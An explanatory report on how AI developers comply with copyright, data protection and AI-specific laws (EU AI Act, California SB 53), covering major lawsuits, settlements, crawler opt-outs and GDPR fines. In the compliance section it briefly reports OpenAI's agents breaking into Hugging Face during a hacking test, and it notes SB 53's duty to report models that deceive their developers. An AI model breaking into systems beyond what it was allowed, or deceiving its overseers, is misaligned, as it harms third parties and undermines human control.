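# AI developers' compliance with regulation and the arguments for democratic control of AI development

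## What rules bind AI developers, and what counts as breaking them?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models rather than only using them. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. These models can write prose and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks.

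Laws on copyright, personal data and consumer protection predate today's AI models, and courts and regulators are still working out how they apply. A few newer laws deal specifically with AI, chiefly the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53. Compliance means doing what an applicable rule requires, whether or not the company agrees with it. Judging whether a developer has complied takes care, because different rules apply at different stages of building a model and many accusations end without a verdict.

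### From data to release

To build a model, developers first download text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and convert the rest into a format the model can learn from. Every download is a copy, so copyright law applies from the start. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, concluded that these steps clearly involve the owner's right of reproduction and may infringe it unless the developer has a licence or a defence. The main defence in the United States is fair use, which allows some copying without permission and which courts decide by weighing four factors. Data protection law also applies, because the same web pages hold names, photographs and private details of living people.

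The developer then pre-trains the model by showing it billions or trillions of examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower data and with feedback that rewards good answers. The developer makes further copies during training when it moves the dataset to fast storage and loads works in batches.

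It is harder to say whether the finished weights are themselves a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks they can be if the model has memorised substantial protected parts of a work, in which case a company that took no part in the training could infringe just by copying the weights. Judges have reached different results at an early stage of litigation. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called the claim that Meta's models were themselves infringing works "nonsensical", while the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI* let a similar claim proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that protected elements of their art remained in the model.

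The laws specific to AI also start to apply during training. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's online archive, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's guidance, so this duty can apply before they have anything to sell.

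Developers then test what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For years no law required such tests, and Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary. The AI Act now requires evaluations and risk assessments for models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish.

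Before releasing a model, and sometimes instead of releasing it, a company uses it internally, for instance to write code or run research. Consumer law has little application to this use because there is no customer. But SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. A company may release a model as a product such as a chatbot, as a paid connection for other companies' software, or as weights that anyone can download. Consumer protection law then applies in full, and both AI laws require the developer to disclose information about the model. Copyright and data protection law remain relevant because a released model can reproduce a protected text or a private fact.

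### Who enforces each law

Copyright gives creators exclusive rights over their works, including the right to copy them. In the United States the owner enforces those rights by suing. The remedies include damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the court finds the infringement wilful, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*.

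Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for each use of such information, and national authorities enforce it with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The United States has no general federal equivalent and relies on state laws and sector-specific federal rules.

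Consumer protection law bars companies from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it, and they can apply it to a chatbot without a statute that mentions AI.

The AI Act sets duties according to risk, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls its enforcement model hybrid. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities police most other AI systems. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose model developers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover.

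California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for testing models for severe risks and responding to those risks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check them. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

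These differences in who may enforce a law affect how strongly a lack of cases suggests compliance. Any copyright owner with a lawyer can sue, so disputes surface quickly. A Californian who believes that a developer has ignored its own safety framework cannot sue for the penalty and must rely on the Attorney General to act. A year without an SB 53 case might mean that every developer complied, or that the Attorney General had other priorities.

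### Four sources of obligation

Statutes bind every company that fits their terms, whether or not it consents. A statutory duty can apply before anyone has the power to punish a breach. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. A developer that fell short during that year was still breaking the law.

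Court orders and settlements bind only the parties to a dispute. A company that disobeys an order risks punishment for contempt of court, while one that breaks a private settlement faces a claim for breach of contract. A company can be bound by an order without having lost in court. For example, after Concord Music Group sued Anthropic over song lyrics, the two agreed to a January 2025 order that has since required Anthropic to maintain guardrails against infringing outputs. The court approved the order without deciding whether Anthropic had infringed.

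A company can also take on duties by agreement with a regulator. The FTC often closes an investigation with a consent order, in which the company accepts terms such as deleting data or submitting to audits, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Breaking a consent order can bring civil penalties even if the original conduct carried none. Similarly, if a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the AI Act lets the Commission make them binding.

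Voluntary promises are not legally binding in themselves. The best-known example in Europe is the Code of Practice, which gives developers a recognised way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it and Meta did not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Meta broke no rule by declining to sign, but it must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does.

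A voluntary commitment can later become legally binding. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and nearly all of that was voluntary. SB 53 then made it a violation of California civil law for a large developer to depart from its own framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, treats this kind of mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The drawback is that the company largely writes its own obligation, and a cautious framework exposes it to more liability than a vague one. Consumer law can have a related effect, since a public promise that a company never meant to keep may count as deception.

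### Five responses to a rule

A developer that dislikes a rule has several courses open to it, most of them lawful.

| Response | Lawful? | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | Yes | A developer thinks SB 53 is pointless but publishes a safety framework and follows it. |
| Reading the rule narrowly | Only if the reading is correct | A developer gives fifty business customers a new model "for evaluation" and publishes no transparency report, because SB 53 does not count access mainly for evaluation as deployment. |
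| Challenging it in court | Yes | A developer asks a judge to strike down a disclosure law as unconstitutional, and obeys the law while it waits. |
| Lobbying to change it | Yes, within the rules on disclosure, campaign money and bribery | A developer pays for a campaign for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. |
| Ignoring it | No | A developer learns that it is collecting medical records with no legal basis and carries on because it expects a small fine. |

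Most of the difficulty in deciding what counts as a breach comes from companies reading rules narrowly. If a court later rejects a company's reading, the company was in breach all along. Fair use works this way in practice, since the developer copies first and a judge rules on the defence years later. Filing a legal challenge does not normally suspend a rule. A developer may lawfully sue, but it is probably breaking the law if it stops complying before a court pauses the rule.

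Reading a rule narrowly and disregarding it can look the same from outside. The law often distinguishes them by what the company believed. A copyright owner who proves wilful infringement can win five times the ordinary maximum for each work. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Internal emails and legal advice are therefore important evidence in these disputes, but the public seldom sees them unless a case goes far enough for the other side to obtain them.

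### How much has anyone proved?

An allegation is an unproven claim. The complaint that opens a lawsuit consists of allegations. When a company asks the judge to dismiss the case at the start, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach. The artists in *Andersen* passed this test, which did not require them to prove that the model contains their work.

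Official inquiries belong at this level too. Neither a request for information nor a formal investigation implies a breach. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over sexualised images linked to its Grok AI tool, under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions that investigation as an example of earlier EU scrutiny of generative AI.

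A regulator's finding carries more weight. It is a formal decision that a breach took place, made after the regulator has examined evidence and heard the company. The Commission's draft procedure for AI Act cases would give developers rights of defence (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026), and a company can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The Commission can find a breach of the AI Act and impose the fine itself, but California's Attorney General has to persuade a court. An announcement by the Attorney General that a developer has violated SB 53 would therefore still be an allegation.

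When a company settles without admitting liability, it pays or changes its conduct, the other side drops its claims, and no one rules on whether the company broke the law. A large payment suggests that the company saw a serious risk of losing, but even a company with a decent defence can have good reason to settle if the possible award is large enough. In a copyright suit over 100,000 works, statutory damages would start at $75 million and could in theory reach $15 billion.

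A final judgment is the court's decision on the whole case. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that the facts alleged are more likely true than not, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. Judges often rule on single issues before that, and may find in a developer's favour on one set of copies while leaving another set for trial. Even a final judgment can be appealed for a time, and a US trial judge's view of fair use does not bind other judges. Rulings reported in headlines as declaring AI training legal or illegal are usually much narrower.

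Harm does not prove that a developer broke a rule. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. The law requires developers to report when their loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, causes a death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens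 in a test designed to provoke the deception. Other laws may still apply to the break-in.

Whether developers obey the rules on AI development is a separate question from whether companies, governments or the public should make those rules.

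## Is it legal to train AI on copyrighted work?

Sometimes it is. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, in cases where the model had not reproduced the books for users. One of them also wrote that training without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. EU law has no general fair-use defence, but it permits much automated copying unless the copyright owner opts out. Courts are still deciding what that permission covers.

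### Where the copying happens

A developer copies works when it acquires them and trains on them, and it may also be responsible for copies in the model's weights and answers. A court can rule differently on each kind of copying.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a suit by three authors, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how the maker of Claude collected books and used them to train its models. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. From 2024 it also bought millions of printed books, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The company put both sets in a central library that it meant to keep forever. To train a model, engineers copied selected books into a working set, made cleaned versions without headers and page numbers,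 and converted those into tokens, which are short runs of characters represented as numbers. The training process then copied the tokens repeatedly. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made.

Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the trained models had memorised the authors' books and so contained compressed copies of them. But Anthropic had put filters between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing text. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered similar facts about Meta's Llama models in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Even with prompts designed to extract memorised text, Meta's expert could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the thirteen plaintiffs' books.

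Some chatbots also search the web while they answer, so they copy pages long after training has ended.

### The four fair-use factors

In a US case the developer has to show that its copying was fair.

Courts judge the purpose and character of the use mainly by whether the copying is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Alsup and Chhabria both thought training was plainly transformative, since people read novels for pleasure but use language models to edit emails, translate documents or write code. A commercial motive counts against the developer, but Chhabria gave Meta's little weight, even though the company expected generative AI to bring in at least $460 billion over ten years.

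A startup called Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit court of appeals that this was not fair use, because Ross used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with their owner. Ross's software only returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no text of its own.

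The nature of the copyrighted work is a fair use factor that favours authors when the work is creative. Both California judges counted it against the developers, though it seldom decides a case. Meta argued that it had used the books only for statistical information about their text. Chhabria replied that statistics about word order and word choice come from the author's expression, which is what copyright protects.

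Copying whole books would normally weigh against a developer's fair use defense. Both judges excused it, partly because the public received little or none of the text. Alsup also pointed to the enormous volume of text that training requires, and Chhabria reasoned that a whole book does more to train a model than half of one.

The two judges disagreed about the effect on the market. Chhabria identified three kinds of harm that an author might try to show. The first is that a model might reproduce the book, which Llama did not do. The second is that unlicensed training might deprive the author of licence fees, but both judges refused to count that loss. Chhabria considered the argument circular, since every unlicensed use costs the owner a fee for that use. The third is market dilution, in which the model makes it cheap to produce many competing works and readers buy some of those instead of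 the author's, even though none of them copies the author's text.

Alsup dismissed this theory. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria called the comparison "inapt", because one person with a language model can generate books far faster than a class of schoolchildren could. He expected the dilution argument to win many future cases. But these plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered no evidence that it had hurt their sales. Meta's expert found no discernible effect from Llama 3's release. Meta therefore won, but the ruling covers only those thirteen authors.

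| Factor | Anthropic: training | Anthropic: pirated library | Meta: training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours developer | Favours authors | Favours developer |
| Nature of the work | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors |
| Amount copied | Favours developer | Favours authors | Favours developer |
| Market effect | Favours developer | Favours authors | Authors lacked evidence |
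| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

### Why two judges in one district disagreed

No appeals court had yet ruled on AI training, so each judge was free to reach his own view. The statute lists the four fair use factors but doesn't specify their weight. Alsup thought copyright protects authors from copies of their work, but not from competition. Chhabria thought copyright's central purpose is to preserve the incentive to create, so a flood of competing books matters even if none of them infringes.

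They also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the central library as a separate use and found no justification for filling it from pirate sites. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training. They differed partly because the facts did. Anthropic kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, whereas Chhabria saw no evidence that Meta had downloaded books for any purpose other than training. But Alsup also doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, while Chhabria thought that calling the download piracy assumed it was not fair use.

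An author with good evidence of lost sales would therefore prefer Chhabria's approach, and one with good evidence of piracy would prefer Alsup's.

Dilution will be hard to prove even before a sympathetic judge. Chhabria said the right comparison is with a world where language models exist but nobody trained them on copyrighted books. An author would have to show that AI-generated competitors reduced sales, and that models trained on licensed and out-of-copyright text would have done noticeably less damage. The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory in its May 2025 report, while conceding that it was uncharted territory.

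### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. He had rejected its fair-use defence but had not entered a final judgment of infringement. He then certified a class action, which turned a dispute with three authors into one covering hundreds of thousands of books. Anthropic settled in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

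The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, as ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported. That is far fewer than seven million because the pirate libraries held many duplicates and the class included only books with a timely US copyright registration. Here is how the payment compares with the damages that a jury could have awarded under the statute:

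| | Per book | For 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,110 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the wilful maximum. The judge awarded the authors' lawyers just over $101 million, which leaves about $2,900 per book before other costs. An author may have to share that with a publisher. Claims Journal put the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but damages that high would require well over a million books, even at the wilful maximum.

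The wilful rate was a real possibility because a co-founder had downloaded libraries he knew were pirated, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. Martínez-Olguín answered that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial.

The money compensates for piracy and does not buy a licence to train. The deal resolves only past liability for the pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, and some authors and publishers who opted out are still suing. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could lawfully have trained on the same books by buying and scanning one second-hand copy of each, and the authors would have received nothing.

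### Where the American cases stand

Because *Bartz* settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling that training was fair use. *Kadrey* may still reach an appeals court. In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal his decision, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026).

The plaintiffs are also pursuing a separate claim that Meta distributed their books. Meta downloaded the pirate libraries by torrenting, a method in which each user's computer can pass pieces of a file on to others. On 19 October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who took part in the decisions to download or torrent the libraries, according to *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) from PayAuthors, a tracker that serves authors. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated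 data that it has since deleted. The order only requires Meta to hand over evidence, and no court has found that Meta distributed the plaintiffs' books. On 28 October Chhabria took over three more author suits against the company, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

The Third Circuit's decision against Ross on 29 September 2026 was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large cases are. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, says in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) that the decision should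 worry the makers of generative AI. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should not have given Westlaw's headnotes copyright protection so readily, because there are few ways to state a point of law.

Madigan probably reads the case too broadly. Ross copied a rival's product to replace it, and the judges were careful to say they were not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling would matter more to a developer that trained on a news archive and then sold a news service.

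*The New York Times v. OpenAI* comes closer to those facts. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, alleging that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word and answer questions that would otherwise send readers to its site. Chhabria had singled out news as a market that language models could greatly harm, because readers mostly want an accurate account of events and care less about who wrote it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers in the combined litigation were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment as of 2 November 2026. They claim rights in 10.8 million works, and if all of them qualified for statutory damages, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion.

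Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported that the US Justice Department sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability. The judge does not have to follow the department's advice.

### Europe's exception and its opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not expressly reserved the right. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable. In the United States, however, an owner's objection does not settle whether copying is fair use.

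European courts have disagreed about what a trained model contains. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this amounted to copying. It ruled that the mining exception did not cover this copying, because memorising a song goes beyond analysing it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could appeal.

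A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. During the trial, Getty, a photo agency, dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It then argued that the image model Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain. The judge rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures. She did find limited trademark infringement where the model had reproduced Getty's watermark, and she later let Getty appeal on the copyright point. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because GEMA could show that the model reproduced its songs, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no images.

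The EU's Court of Justice is now considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot used the publisher's articles to answer questions. On 3 November 2026, an Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, said that Gemini's use of publishers' articles in its answers may breach copyright rules, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). His advice does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

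His view of training was more favorable to developers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the question as hypothetical, since nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and warns that some of its comments on such matters are provisional. Szpunar accepted that training involves copying, but he saw no conflict with the normal exploitation of works and no unreasonable prejudice to their owners, two of the conditions for any copyright exception. If the court agrees, European developers could train on openly available work whose owner has not opted out, and still owe publishers for their chatbots' use of current news.

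### Do crawlers respect opt-outs?

The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the crawlers, or automated visitors, it does not want. The file is only a request, so a crawler can fetch the pages anyway. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and honouring opt-outs, and signatories of the Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt. American law gives the file much less force. In late 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files.

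Many more websites now opt out of AI training. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within about a year, robots.txt restrictions had closed off at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, one of those datasets.

Whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt depends on the type of crawler. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2024) found that most AI crawlers run by large companies obeyed it, while most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues changed the instructions on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers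 charge AI bots for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in mid-2025. TollBit profits from publishers' concern, so its figures deserve some caution, but the academic studies also found weak compliance among crawlers that serve live answers.

All these studies can miss a bot that disguises itself as an ordinary visitor. Even if every bot obeyed opt-outs, developers could still get the work in other ways. About two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, so a site that blocked only Meta's crawler could still have ended up in Llama. An opt-out also doesn't affect copies that developers already hold, or a pirated book on somebody else's server.

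### Should developers have to pay?

Developers say that a model learns from a book much as a person does, and that learning is not copying. Alsup largely agreed, calling it "unthinkable" to charge readers each time they recalled a book or drew on it in their own writing. But his comparison applies only once the reader has the book, and he insisted that readers may have to pay to get it. Chhabria added that a model reads differently from a person, since training it means predicting missing words billions or trillions of times and produces a tool that anyone can use to generate text at scale. The analogy is a fair reason to let models learn facts and style, which copyright does not protect anyway, but it does little to explain why a company should get the books for free.

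The other main argument is that nobody could license training data at the necessary scale. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) noted that OpenAI and Meta, among others, have called unlicensed training legal and necessary. Meta tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million, but only one publisher sent a price. Meta found that individual authors, not publishers, usually owned the rights to license books for AI training, and that no organisation licensed those rights collectively.

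Rights holders can answer that the companies gave up on licensing early. Meta abandoned its talks after confirming that a pirate library contained most of the books that certain publishers were offering. Anthropic's head of book acquisition sent "an email or two" to major publishers and let the conversations lapse. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop AI development. He wrote that a developer that loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence, and that companies expecting revenues in the billions or trillions would find a way to pay.

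Licensing has grown since those talks. OpenAI signed with the Associated Press in 2023 and with News Corp in 2024, in a deal that The Wall Street Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title for a three-year licence to a technology company. The publisher would receive the same amount, bringing the total to $5,000 per title, which is more than Anthropic paid per book to settle piracy claims.

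These deals show that developers can license large catalogues. They are weaker evidence of a market for training rights alone, because news agreements often also allow chatbots to display current articles in their answers. The deals may not help copyright holders much in court, since Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. But Judge Stephanos Bibas, who ruled against Ross in the district court before the appeal, did count harm to a potential market for AI training data, so a court elsewhere could still treat the growth of licensing as evidence against fair use.

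Licensing requires finding and paying copyright owners, and the Anthropic settlement shows that this is possible for nearly half a million works, since authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the books it covers. However, those books had copyright registrations and catalogue numbers, which most web pages lack, and tracing the author of an old forum post would usually cost more than any plausible fee. Collective licensing, which already pays songwriters for radio play, could spread that cost across many owners, but authors would first have to give an organisation the right to act for them.

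## Have developers obeyed the rules on personal data and training-data disclosure?

European regulators have accused several developers of using personal data unlawfully, but few of those accusations have led to a ruling that still stands. In the best-known case, a court cancelled the company's fine without deciding whether it had broken the law. Developers have delayed some training and given people more ways to object to the use of their data. Newer laws require developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has sued to overturn California's law.

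### Why training strains data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using people's information even when they have posted it publicly. Developers can rarely rely on consent for scraped data, because they have no relationship with the people who wrote or appear on the pages and usually cannot contact them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that the lack of a robots.txt file on a website does not amount to consent.

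Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis for using personal data without people's permission. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how regulators should apply the three-step test for this basis to AI models. First, the developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and building a chatbot can qualify. Second, it must need the personal data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way to achieve it equally well. A company teaching a model Portuguese may need millions of ordinary web pages, but not the phone numbers on them. Third, the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not override the developer's interest.

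The last step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, people can expect developers to collect what they post on an open site that warns of scraping, but not what they post on a site that blocks bots and expressly forbids AI training. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no safeguards against misuse, fails the test. The developer of a text model would generally pass if it used only freely accessible material that people had clearly chosen to make public, respected copyright opt-outs, limited memorisation and disclosed its sources. A crawl of the whole web is harder to defend because it also collects what people have written about each other.

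Using sensitive data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, requires a further exemption. The EU's Court of Justice has held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can make the whole collection unlawful. Applied literally, that would rule out almost any web-scale dataset. The EDPB's draft offers a narrow exception, based on a case about search engines. A developer may be able to defend collecting sensitive data by accident if it filtered its sources beforehand, deletes such data when it finds them and stops the model from revealing them.

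People can object when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. But they can only object if they know a developer has their data. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the EDPB accepts a public notice instead. It also suggests opt-out lists that people can join before scraping starts.

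A developer can delete a page from a dataset much more easily than it can remove what a model learned from that page, because training spreads information across billions of weights. Filters can stop a chatbot from repeating a person's address, but the address may remain in the weights. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a trained model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through ordinary questions. Otherwise the GDPR still applies to the model, and people may have a right to erasure that the developer cannot easily fulfil.

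If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. But if the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB thinks the unlawful training should not affect its later use. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the 2026 draft's acknowledgement that models cannot easily unlearn, but complains that its requirements do not always reflect this. The complaint is fair, although a looser rule would reward developers for collecting data before asking permission. In November 2025, before the draft appeared, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make legitimate interests a clearer legal basis for AI training.

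### How four companies responded

| Company | What others demanded | What the company did | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Italy blocked ChatGPT, then imposed a €15 million fine | Changed its service, then appealed | None, because a court annulled the fine |
| Meta | A German consumer group sought to stop training on users' posts | Delayed training by about a year, then won in court | None |
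| X | Ireland's regulator sought to stop Grok's training on users' posts | Gave up one batch of posts | None |
| Clearview AI | Several countries imposed fines and ordered it to delete residents' data | Disputed their jurisdiction | No known payment of the European fines |

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. In April the Garante suspended the block on condition that OpenAI make a list of changes. OpenAI expanded its privacy notices and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and the service returned within weeks.

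The Garante continued its investigation, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also accused the company of failing to report the March breach to it, explain its use of data properly or check users' ages.

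OpenAI appealed to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. It also declared the guarantee void, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

The court decided only that the Garante lacked the power to act. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU base leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could investigate. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it issued the fine.

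The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before February 2024, and it had sent the Irish regulator its files on continuing violations. The judge rejected this distinction in Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the violations before it could determine which regulator had jurisdiction.

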